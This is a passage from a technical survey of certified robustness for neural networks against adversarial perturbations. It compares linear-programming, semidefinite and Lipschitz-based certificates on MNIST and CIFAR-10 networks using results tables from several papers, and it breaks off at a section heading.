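In the earlier example with two neurons, both can switch at the origin. Their pre-activations run from −2ε to 2ε, so both slopes are ½. The weighted gradient is ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (1, 0), which contributes ε. The last sum contributes another ε per neuron, so the total increase is 3ε, the same as with the triangles.

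The middle term has the same form as the quantity in the gradient SDP bound, ε times the ℓ₁ norm of a gradient. The gradient bound uses the worst slopes that any activation pattern could produce, while the linear bound uses the slopes for one particular image and adds an amount for each neuron that can switch.

In a deeper network, a backward pass from the output computes the weighted slopes. It is ordinary backpropagation, except that a switching neuron multiplies the signal by a fraction instead of 0 or 1. Wong and Kolter call this pass the dual network because its values form a valid solution of the linear program's dual.

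The method also needs the limits l and u in every layer. It finds them one layer at a time, bounding each neuron as if it were an output. Interval arithmetic would take less computation, but Wong and Kolter found its bounds far too loose on untrained networks. In one random network with four hidden layers, an output that varied between 1.81 and 1.85 had interval limits of −11.68 and 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were not much use for robust classification. Later work on interval training overturned that judgement.

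Wong and Kolter train the network by replacing the scores in the cross-entropy loss with upper bounds on the nine wrong classes' margins. The resulting loss is at least as large as the cross-entropy loss at the worst point in the ball, and gradient descent can minimise it directly. Unlike the SDP penalty, it depends on the training images and the radius. Some MNIST runs failed to converge when started at the full radius of 0.1, so Wong and Kolter started at 0.05 and increased the radius over the first half of training.

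The bound can also screen unlabeled inputs. If it shows that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball around an input, the input cannot be an altered version of an image within ε that the network would classify differently. This partly answers Cullen and colleagues' objection about deployment, because a certified answer can be wrong only if the network also misclassifies the original image or the attacker changed it by more than ε. The screen also flags some harmless inputs.

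### Early results of linear training

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. Wong and Kolter used the same architecture for images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photos of house numbers (SVHN). They used a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to recognise human activities from smartphone sensors (HAR).

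| Task | Radius | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, LP training | PGD error, LP training | Certified error, LP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For SVHN, Wong and Kolter also give a certified error of 42.09%. On the ordinary networks, PGD produced errors of 64% to 83%, and the linear bound certified nothing on the three image tasks. LP training brought the certified error close to the PGD error but lowered clean accuracy, and on Fashion-MNIST the clean error more than doubled.

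Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake later measured how loose the linear certificate was on MNIST in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Their verifier gives each switching neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches the combinations, so its answer is exact if it finishes in time. For the LP-trained convolutional network, it finished on every test digit and gave a true worst-case error of 4.38%. The linear certificate had overstated this error by less than 1.5 percentage points.

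The linear-programming bound is tight on the LP-trained network because few of its neurons can switch between active and inactive. Tjeng and colleagues found that, for an average digit, 121 of the network's 4,804 neurons could switch. In an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, 546 could, and exact verification took 136 seconds per digit instead of 3.5. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar difference on MNIST. Linear bounds were very loose on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and much closer to the true error on LP-trained ones. Solving the linear programs fully improved the bound only modestly on LP-trained networks at a radius of 0.1, so the shortcut through the dual network had made the bound only slightly looser.

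Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. The exact computation needs a pass for every input coordinate and another for every switching neuron. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's size.

### Larger networks, and what they gained

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) removed this obstacle by using random vectors to estimate ℓ₁ norms. Much of the computation had gone into finding the ℓ₁ norms of long vectors, because each entry needed its own pass. If the entries of a random vector are independent draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, its dot product with a fixed vector ν also follows a Cauchy distribution, and the median absolute value of that product is exactly ‖ν‖₁. A few dozen random vectors are therefore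 enough to estimate the norm, and the computation grows only in proportion to the network's size.

An estimate can fall below the true norm, so it gives no guarantee. Wong and colleagues therefore used estimates only in training and computed the final certificates exactly. On the small MNIST network, training with 50 random vectors gave a certified error of 4.99%, against 4.48% with exact training. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) adapted the linear method to penalise only the more harmful misclassifications. They also found that estimation made the results slightly worse, and kept the exact computation for MNIST.

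The scaling paper also extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The largest had 107,496 hidden neurons, and one pass through the training data took 28 minutes. The table shows some of the results, including those on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Task and network | Radius | Clean error, one network | Certified error, one network | Clean error, cascade | Certified error, cascade |
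|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 1.37% | 4.99% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 14.87% | 43.10% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 35.93% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.77% | 70.95% |

A cascade is a series of networks, each trained only on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. Wong and colleagues introduced cascades because training a single network on the bound restrained it too much. Many filters shrank to zero, which left part of the network unused. The cascades lowered the certified error in every row, but in most rows the clean error rose until it nearly equaled the certified error.

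These were the best certified results of their time, though later certified training has much improved on the single-network figures. The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was poor even then. The network misclassified 71% of clean photographs, while the best adversarially trained network had an error of 53% under attack. The result was poor because the network had learned very little, not because the certificate was loose. Tjeng and colleagues found that the true worst-case error of an LP-trained residual network at this radius lay between 77.3% and 77.6%, about one point below its certified error of 78.5%.

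### Each certificate on the other team's network

Wong and Kolter compared a convolutional network with a certified error of 5.82% to a network with one fully connected hidden layer and a certified error of 35%. This is a poor comparison because their architectures differ. A fairer one uses the network that Wong and Kolter supplied to Raghunathan and colleagues, who published measurements of it and their own network in their first paper, then measured both again on 1,000 random test digits in their second.

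| Network and measurement | PGD error | Gradient SDP bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained, first paper | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| SDP-trained, second paper | 15% | 35% | 97% |
| LP-trained, first paper | 22% | 93% | 26% |
| LP-trained, second paper | 18% | 93% | 22% |

The two columns of bounds show certified errors. For the LP-trained network, the PGD error and the linear certificate were both four points lower in the second paper. Random sampling of 1,000 digits would rarely produce a difference that large, so the second network may have had different weights.

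In the first paper, with the architecture held equal, the LP-trained network has a certified error of 26% and a PGD error of 22%, while the SDP-trained network has a certified error of 35% and a PGD error of 15%. Each network's true error lies between its two figures. These ranges overlap, so the certificates alone don't show which network is more robust. Wong and Kolter reported that on networks this small, their method had lower certified error but higher clean error. Both teams called the bounds complementary and suggested combining them.

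Each certificate does strikingly badly on the other network, with certified errors of 93% and 99%, even though PGD fools these networks on only 15% to 22% of digits.

The linear bound fails on the SDP-trained network because of what it adds for neurons that can switch between active and inactive. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for a typical digit, about 75% of that network's hidden neurons (roughly 375) can switch, against about 20% (roughly 100) in the LP-trained network. For a neuron whose pre-activation runs from −1 to 1, the bound adds half the neuron's outgoing weight whenever that weight helps the attacker. A single input cannot push all the neurons to the tops of their relaxation triangles at once, but the linear bound sums most of these amounts as if it could.

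LP training moves pre-activations away from zero around the training digits, which reduces the amount the LP bound adds for neurons that could switch on or off. The SDP penalty doesn't encourage this, because a neuron that sits exactly at its switching point for every digit adds no more to the penalty than one that never switches.

The gradient SDP bound is weak on the LP-trained network because it covers the whole input space. LP training keeps the network flat around digits, where most neurons stay either on or off. Elsewhere the gradient may be steep, because training penalises it only near the training images. The same weakness would explain why the adversarially trained network's certificate is useless, since PGD training also works only near the training digits.

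Exact verification was hard on the SDP-trained network too. Tjeng and colleagues needed 312 seconds per digit on average, far longer than for the LP-trained convolutional network, which had almost ten times as many neurons. About 298 of the 500 neurons could switch between active and inactive. Their verifier reached its 20-minute limit on about 16% of the digits, so the true error is known only to lie between 14.4% and 30.8%.

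They counted fewer switching neurons than the 75% above, and their PGD attack reached only 11.5%. One likely reason is that they required every altered pixel to stay between black and white. Most MNIST pixels are fully black, so this rule halves the range over which they can vary.

On the network trained for the gradient SDP bound, that bound certified 372 of the digits on which the exact verifier had run out of time. Counting those as robust lowers the upper limit from 30.8% to 27.1%.

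### Depth, convolution and the loose bound

Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 network was much weaker than a four-layer convolutional network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained, whose error was only 11% under the attacks tried at a radius of 0.3. Raghunathan and colleagues asked whether their network fell short because the SDP bound was too conservative or because the network had only two layers of weights. Adversarial training on the same small architecture gave a PGD error of 11% at a radius of 0.1, not far below the SDP-trained network's 16%. They concluded that most of the gap with Madry's network came from the lack of depth.

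Later measurements support part of this. The table gives PGD errors on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, taken from both papers by Raghunathan and colleagues and from Tjeng and colleagues.

| Hidden layers | Training | PGD error |
|---|---|---|
| One, fully connected | SDP | 15–16% |
| One, fully connected | Adversarial | 11% |
| Two, fully connected | Adversarial | 9.0% |
| Three, fully connected | Adversarial | 9% |
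| Three, two of them convolutional | Adversarial | 4.1% |

Going from one to three fully connected hidden layers lowers the error by about two points, and making two of the three layers convolutional lowers it by about five more. The exact differences mean little, because the networks differ in width and training settings and the figures from Tjeng and colleagues include the rule about pixel values. But architecture seems to explain most of the gap, and convolution more of it than depth. In their second paper, Raghunathan and colleagues also attribute the lower errors of comparable convolutional networks to the architecture.

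The gradient SDP bound can mathematically handle convolution, although Wong and Kolter describe the method as limited to fully connected networks. A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which many weights are zero or repeated. A network whose only hidden layer was the first convolutional layer of Wong and Kolter's MNIST network would have 3,136 hidden neurons, and the matrix M would grow from 1,285 rows to 3,921. The limit to one hidden layer is harder to remove than the limit to fully connected layers.

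Comparing PGD errors can show how much SDP training harmed the network, but not how far the certified error of 35% overstates the true error, because PGD doesn't use the bound. A tighter certificate from the team's second paper lowered the certified error to 20% on the 1,000 digits. At least 15 of the 35 percentage points therefore came from the looseness of the gradient bound, which is more than the difference in PGD error between this network and the convolutional one in the table.

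Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in the first paper that they were already extending the approach to deeper networks. That work produced the tighter certificate, which applies at any depth, but they used it only to certify networks that were already trained. Certifying each digit took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. At that rate, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take almost three years. Training would not have to solve each program fully, but each image would need its own dual weights, whereas the gradient bound uses one set per pair of classes for the whole dataset.

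In 2022, Wang and colleagues extended the gradient bound to several layers so they could estimate the Lipschitz constants of trained networks. They noted that there were still few well-established ways to train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant over the whole input space under ℓ∞ perturbations.

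## Certifying networks that were not trained for it

The gradient SDP bound certified 65% of test digits on the network trained for it, but only 7% on the LP-trained network. Raghunathan and colleagues designed the activation SDP bound for networks that were not trained for it. This bound requires solving a new semidefinite program for every image and every wrong class.

### One matrix for the whole network

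The bound starts from the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0, which exactly describe a ReLU with pre-activation s and activation z. In a network with one hidden layer, s = Wx. The vector v = (1, x, z) lists the constant 1, the input coordinates and the activations. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in v, so each condition on the network becomes a linear condition on the entries of P.

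| Condition on the network | Condition on the matrix |
|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | P[z] ≥ 0 |
| z ≥ Wx | P[z] ≥ W·P[x] |
| z(z − Wx) = 0 | diagonal of P[zzᵀ] = diagonal of W·P[xzᵀ] |
| l ≤ x ≤ u | diagonal of P[xxᵀ] ≤ (l + u)·P[x] − l·u |

P[x] and P[z] are the entries that pair the constant with x and z, and P[xzᵀ] is the block of products between inputs and activations. The last row comes from multiplying out (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when x lies between l and u.

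The program maximises the margin, a weighted sum of the entries in P[z]. It requires P to have no negative eigenvalues, but no longer requires P to come from a single vector. Dropping that requirement is the only step that makes the bound loose.

For a deeper network, v lists the activations of every layer, and the conditions relate each layer to the one before it. For an MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the matrix has 1,135 rows.

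In the picture of arrows, the equation z(z − s) = 0 makes the arrow for z perpendicular to the arrow for z − s. The tip of z's arrow therefore lies on a circle that has s's arrow as its diameter. Each variable's value is the component of its arrow along the constant's arrow. If s's arrow has length |s| and a component a in that direction, the activation can be at most (a + |s|)/2. When s's arrow has no sideways component, this maximum equals ReLU(a), which is a if a is positive and zero otherwise. A sideways component makes s's arrow longer, which raises the maximum above ReLU(a).

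The earlier example with two neurons shows how the activation bound differs from the gradient bound, which failed to certify the input (−1, 0) at ε = 0.45 even though the margin stays at −1 throughout the ball. In the activation bound, each pre-activation arrow is the reverse of the constant's unit-length arrow plus a deviation of some length r, and the formula limits the activation to at most r²/4. By the parallelogram law, the two squared deviations add up to at most 4ε². The margin can therefore rise by at most ε², or about 0.20, so it stays negative and the certificate succeeds. The linear bound does slightly better on this input because it sets the output of a neuron that stays off to exactly zero.

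### Limits on intermediate activations

The bound is loose because the vectors can have sideways components, so its tightness depends on the conditions that limit the vectors' length. At the input, the condition in the last row of the table confines each pixel's vector to a ball of radius ε around its clean value.

A hidden activation is an input to the next layer, so it needs a similar limit. Raghunathan and colleagues apply the same condition to every hidden layer, computing l and u by interval arithmetic. Suppose a hidden activation is 1 and feeds a single neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1. The next activation should also be 1. If the first activation has limits of 0 and 2, the condition keeps its arrow's squared length at or below 2, and the next activation can reach (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. With limits of 0 and 10, the squared length can reach 10 and the next activation about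 2.08.

Without these conditions, the program still gave a finite and valid bound, but the certified error was above 90%. Interval limits were good enough to support the program in this way, although Wong and Kolter had found them far too loose to certify a network directly.

### Why the bound does not depend on matched training

The gradient bound needs a network that is flat everywhere, and the linear bound needs one in which few neurons can switch between active and inactive. The activation SDP bound depends much less on either property. Steep gradients far from the image don't affect it, because the program covers only a ball around that image. Neurons that can switch do loosen the bound, but because they share inputs, the program's constraints prevent them from all reaching the upper limits of their triangle relaxations at once.

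Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the semidefinite bound is much tighter than the linear bound on untrained networks with random weights. They took d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons, drew every incoming weight at random from −1 and +1, and added up the activations. The linear bound on this sum is at least md/2, because the triangle around each neuron allows all m neurons to have an activation of d/2 at once, even when every input is zero. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the linear bound is larger by a factor that grows like √d.

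The proof uses the spectral norm. The squared lengths of the input vectors sum to at most d, and a large random matrix doesn't stretch any vector by a factor of much more than √m + √d. So in this setting the activation bound, like the gradient SDP bound, is never looser than the spectral bound.

The semidefinite relaxation takes 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear program. The bound was not used in training because it needs separate dual weights for every image.

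### The 2018 networks under a common certificate

Raghunathan and colleagues applied the new activation bound to three networks trained without it: the SDP-trained network, the LP-trained network, and an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers. The table gives errors on the same 1,000 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1.

| Network | PGD error | Best earlier certificate | Activation SDP bound |
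|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| LP-trained | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| Adversarially trained | 9% | 100% | 18% |

For each of the first two networks, the best earlier certificate was the one used in its training. Those certificates gave a certified error of 22% for the LP-trained network and 35% for the SDP-trained one. When the same certificate is applied to both, each has a certified error of 20%, and the SDP-trained network has a slightly lower error under PGD attack.

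The SDP-trained network's true error on these digits lies between 15% and 20%, so training on the gradient bound had made it much more robust than its own certificate of 35% showed. The LP-trained network's own certificate was at most 4 percentage points too high.

The new bound also beat exact search on the SDP-trained network. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier ran out of time on many digits and could only show that the true error was at most 30.8%, even though it had a smaller set of perturbations to check because it required pixels to stay between black and white.

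Some of the remaining gap between the bound and PGD may come from weak attacks. After the PGD attack, the right class still led by an average of 4.5 on certified digits but only 1.2 on uncertified ones. Raghunathan and colleagues suspected that a stronger attack would make the network misclassify some of the uncertified digits.

### A solver for convolutional networks

The standard solver could not handle much larger networks because its memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues replaced it with a solver that works on the dual, where any non-negative weights give a valid bound. Each step needs an eigenvector of a matrix, which the solver finds with the Lanczos algorithm, as the 2018 training loop did. Lanczos only multiplies the matrix by vectors, so the solver never stores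 the matrix, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Because the matrix comes from the network's layers, each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass. A Lanczos run took about 0.2 seconds on a large convolutional network, while an exact eigenvalue computation took 5 minutes, so the team used the exact computation only for the final certificate. Small networks needed at most 15 minutes per problem on one graphics card, and convolutional ones at most 3 hours.

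The table shows verified accuracy on 500 test images. The training column describes what each network's loss included.

| Task and network | Training | Radius | PGD accuracy | Linear bound | Activation SDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | SDP | 0.1 | 86.4% | 39.5% | 85.2% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | LP | 0.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | Adversarial | 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
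| MNIST, two hidden layers | Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | Half adversarial, half ordinary | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | Adversarial | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

On the adversarially trained MNIST convolutional network, verified accuracy was 0.4% with the linear bound and 87.8% with the semidefinite bound. With the linear bound alone, the network would have seemed useless to anyone who needed a proof of robustness, even though PGD fooled it less often than it fooled any of the small networks.

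The new solver computes the same relaxation as the old one, so it cannot by itself tighten the bound. On ten digits, the average gap between the PGD result and the relaxation's optimum was 0.80 in units of the margin, and the solver's inexactness added only 0.10. Most of the improvement on the small adversarially trained network came from better intermediate limits. With interval limits, the solver certified 83.0% of digits, close to the 2018 result of 82%. With limits from CROWN, a method that propagates linear bounds through the layers, it certified 91.2%, even though linear bounds alone were nearly useless as certificates on this kind of network.

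Dathathri and colleagues also certified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which turns a short latent code into a picture of a digit. No one could have trained this network for robustness to pixel changes, because it produces images instead of classifying them. They had to show that small changes to the code could not push the squared distance between the picture and the original above a threshold. A semidefinite program can represent this distance directly because it is quadratic, whereas a linear program must approximate it. The semidefinite bound worked for changes about 50 times as large as interval bounds could handle.

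### Same weights, different figures

Dathathri and colleagues reused the weights of the SDP-trained, LP-trained and three-hidden-layer adversarially trained networks from the 2018 work, yet the linear bound certified more digits on all three in 2020 than in 2018. The share rose from 3% to 39.5% on the SDP-trained network, from zero to 26.6% on the adversarially trained network, and only from 78% to 79.4% on the LP-trained network. Neither paper explains the difference.

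Tighter intermediate limits could explain the change on the adversarially trained network, because the 2018 linear bound used interval limits there. They cannot explain the change on the SDP-trained network, because it has a single hidden layer and interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of every pre-activation.

A smaller set of allowed perturbations is a more likely reason. If the 2020 team restricted every pixel to values between black and white, as Tjeng and colleagues did, most MNIST pixels could vary over only half the range. Fewer neurons could then switch on or off, and every certificate would improve. This would fit the smaller rise in the semidefinite figure for the SDP-trained network, from 80% to 85.2%, which better optimisation is unlikely to explain. The choice of test digits may also have contributed.

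For networks trained in the same way, the linear bound certifies 42% in one 2026 paper and 12% in another. Comparing two certificates within one paper is therefore much safer than comparing one certificate across papers.

### Depth and training radius

In both the 2018 and 2020 comparisons, the adversarially trained network had the highest verified accuracy of the three small networks. This does not show that adversarial training plus a good verifier beats training on a certificate, because the networks differ in other ways. The adversarially trained network has three hidden layers, while the others have one. It was also trained with perturbations of radius 0.3, three times the test radius, whereas the SDP penalty contains no radius and was tuned for 0.1.

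The training radius can matter a great deal. Dathathri and colleagues trained the smaller CIFAR-10 architecture adversarially at two radii and certified both networks at 2/255.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Linear bound | Activation SDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2/255 | 68.7% | 53.8% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| 4.4/255 | 56.4% | 49.4% | 38.9% | 40.0% |

Doubling the training radius raised the linear bound's verified accuracy almost to that of the semidefinite bound. The training does not use a bound, so the network still counts as verification-agnostic, but the larger radius made it far easier to verify. It also lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The semidefinite bound's main advantage here was that it could certify the more accurate network, trained at the smaller radius, about as well as the less accurate one.

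A fairer test of the two training methods would have included the adversarially trained network from the first 2018 paper, which had the same architecture as the SDP-trained one and a PGD error of only 11%. Neither later comparison includes it. If the activation SDP bound gave that network a certified error well below 20%, adversarial training would outperform SDP training on the same architecture.

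### Where the bound loosens

The gap between accuracy under PGD attack and accuracy verified by the semidefinite bound widens on larger networks. The two convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10 were both adversarially trained at about the test radius. The one with roughly 10,000 neurons had 53.8% accuracy under PGD and 39.6% verified accuracy, a gap of 14 points. The one with roughly 20,000 neurons had 64.0% and 32.8%, a gap of 31 points. Choosing between them by verified accuracy alone would favor the smaller network, even though PGD breaks it more often.

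The gap also grows with larger perturbations. On the MNIST convolutional architecture, it was 7 points for a network trained and tested at a radius of 0.1, and 37 points for one trained and tested at 0.3. Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap grow further in preliminary experiments with still larger networks. They concluded that the solver's low memory use was not enough, and that meaningful guarantees for such networks would need a better relaxation or optimisation method.

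Their 2020 comparison with exact search is now out of date. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers, they certified 79.2% of digits, against 34.4% for an earlier mixed-integer verifier. Current branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN split neurons similarly but compute fast linear bounds on a graphics card. So the 2020 figures don't show that a semidefinite bound is still the best way to certify those networks.

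### Combining semidefinite and linear bounds

The strongest recent case for semidefinite bounds over branch and bound comes from *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which certifies networks against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the allowed inputs form a round ball instead of a cube. Ordinary linear bound propagation first encloses this ball in a cube. With n coordinates, the cube's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and the bounds can be looser by the same factor.

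SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that linear propagation finds, but uses a small semidefinite program to compute a better constant term. For example, on the disc of radius 1 around the origin, linear propagation bounds ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) above by (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, and SDP-CROWN bounds it by (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.71. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the disc is √2, so the maximum values of these bounds are 1.71 and 1.41. The true maximum of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is also 1.41.

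The semidefinite program has a closed-form solution, apart from one number per layer that the verifier tunes. This makes the method fast enough for a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons. The table compares verified accuracies. β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear bounds. The bound in the last column is the product of the layers' spectral norms.

| Network | Euclidean radius | PGD accuracy | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms |
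|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 36% | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 17.5% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 5% | 47.5% |

Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to have a small bound on their Lipschitz constant, because otherwise the certificates would have been nearly vacuous. The networks were therefore not verification-agnostic. That training explains why multiplying the norms alone already certifies so much, including 77% on the large MNIST network. SDP-CROWN then adds between 2.5 and 16 percentage points. The results support combining a semidefinite verifier with suitable training. They don't carry over to ordinary networks or to the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, so linear propagation has no round shape to enclose.

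The hybrid's bounds are also somewhat looser than those of a full semidefinite program. On the fully connected MNIST network, a 2023 verifier that solves the full program in low-rank form certified 53% of digits, almost as many as the network classified correctly under PGD attack. It took about 0.3 hours per digit, compared with 2.5 seconds for the hybrid, and was too slow for the other networks.

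### Tighter and faster programs in 2026

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter relaxation than the 2018 one. It splits each pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, both defined to be at least zero, so the product of any two parts is also at least zero. The relaxation replaces these products with dot products of vectors, which are negative when the angle between the vectors exceeds 90 degrees. To rule this out, the method requires every matrix entry that represents such a product to be non-negative. On 100 ReLU networks, the bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

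The added conditions make a standard solver even slower, so Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as a product of two thin ones and optimise those. The resulting problem is no longer convex, so the optimiser can stop at a point that is not the true optimum, and the value there doesn't prove anything. They therefore added a check that searches for a proof that the point is optimal. In their tests, computing time grew in proportion to the network's size rather than to the cube of its size.

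Other work reduces the number of semidefinite programs, which is normally 99 per image for a classifier with 100 classes. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) covers all wrong classes with one program by adding variables that select the most dangerous class. It also removes neurons that stay on throughout the ball, since these can be written as linear functions of earlier neurons. All three networks tested were fully connected and adversarially trained.

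| Task and radius | One program for all classes: certified | Time per image | One program per class, split by layers: certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer, 0.026 | 25 of 96 | 5,896 s | 41 of 96 | 559 s |
| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer, 0.015 | 71 of 100 | 5,054 s | 56 of 100 | 906 s |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121 of 139 | 2,091 s | not completed | 72,136 s |

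The second number in each count is how many images the network classified correctly before any perturbation. With ten classes, the combined program was slower than the older method, and on the narrower network it also certified fewer digits. With 100 classes it was about 35 times as fast, although the older method's time comes from a single image. The CIFAR-100 result shows that the program can handle many classes, but it is little evidence of how the program would do on useful classifiers. The network got only 139 of 1,000 images right, and a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

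A cascade saves time by trying a faster certificate first. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run the linear bound on every digit and the activation SDP bound only on those the linear bound fails to certify. Since every valid certificate is a proof, the cascade certifies any digit that at least one of its methods can certify. On an SDP-trained network at a radius of 0.1, the linear bound certified 42% of digits and the full cascade 88%. The average time per digit fell from 329 minutes to 191. On the LP-trained network, the linear bound certified 82%, so the cascade needed the semidefinite program less often and averaged 59 minutes per digit. Trying versions of the semidefinite program with fewer constraints before the full one reduced the two cascade averages to 111 and 35 minutes.

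In October 2026, Maleki and colleagues added a step between the linear and semidefinite bounds. A two-by-two symmetric matrix with diagonal entries p and q and off-diagonal entry r has no negative eigenvalues exactly when p and q are non-negative and r² ≤ pq. Solvers can treat this as a second-order cone constraint, which takes far less computation than an eigenvalue condition on the whole matrix. The method adds such constraints for at most 32 products per hidden layer, chosen for their likely effect on the margin, and keeps the triangles for all neurons. The table gives its results on an SDP-trained network at a radius of 0.1.

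| Method | Verified accuracy | Minutes per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound | 12.31% | not given |
| Second-order cone bound | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Activation SDP bound | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Cascade of all three, class by class | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| The same cascade with a reduced SDP | 86.15% | 45.06 |

The class-by-class cascade sends only the wrong classes that a faster bound cannot rule out to the next method. It stops as soon as the semidefinite program fails to rule out one class, because the digit then can't be certified.

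The savings are large, but they are measured against a slow baseline. The 2018 paper reported 25 minutes per digit for the same program on fewer processor cores, and the 2020 solver needed at most 15 minutes per problem on a graphics card. Maleki and Adibi report about 35 minutes for each wrong class, which would roughly match the 2018 time if that covered one class instead of all nine. The sample also seems small, at about 65 digits, because all the verified accuracies in the table are whole multiples of 1/65.

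Maleki and colleagues also tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers and ordinary training. The second-order cone bound certified 60% of inputs at a radius of 0.10, while the linear bound already certified none at 0.04. For ordinary training, 60% is surprisingly high. A network's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under attack on the same images, and the ordinary network that Dathathri and colleagues tested was only 46.6% accurate under PGD at a radius of 0.05. The two networks are different, but the 60% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

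On networks trained on interval and linear bounds, the second-order cone verifier and α,β-CROWN were within three percentage points of each other wherever both finished. At 1.5 times the training radius, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card, while the cone verifier finished and certified about 8% of digits. None of these tests compares the two on networks trained without a certificate, where α,β-CROWN would have many more neurons to split.

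All of these verifiers work on networks that are already trained. Maleki and Adibi describe putting such tighter bounds into the training objective as promising, but leave it to future work.

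## Training under a semidefinite limit on the Lipschitz constant

The activation SDP bound was too slow to train on because every image needed its own dual weights. A semidefinite bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L needs only one set of dual weights for all images, and unlike the gradient SDP bound, it works at any depth. L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, with both changes measured in Euclidean length. Since 2020, several groups, mostly from control engineering, have trained networks under a limit on the semidefinite bound.

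### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

When the input moves by a distance δ, the list of scores moves by at most Lδ. The lead of the top class over another class is the difference between two scores. It shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then loses √2 times the distance that the scores move. The answer therefore stays the same within a radius of

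r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Anyone who has a bound on L can compute this certificate from one forward pass.

A large lead certifies only a small radius if L is large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known L, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

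A small L is also of little use if the leads are small. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves both L and every lead, so the predictions and certified radii don't change. Several papers on this kind of training report L and accuracy but no certified radius, which isn't enough to show that a network is more robust.

The certified region is also a Euclidean ball instead of the cube used in 2018, so certified errors for the two regions are not comparable. A Euclidean ball would need a radius of 2.8 to cover the cube of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image.

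### A matrix inequality for the constant

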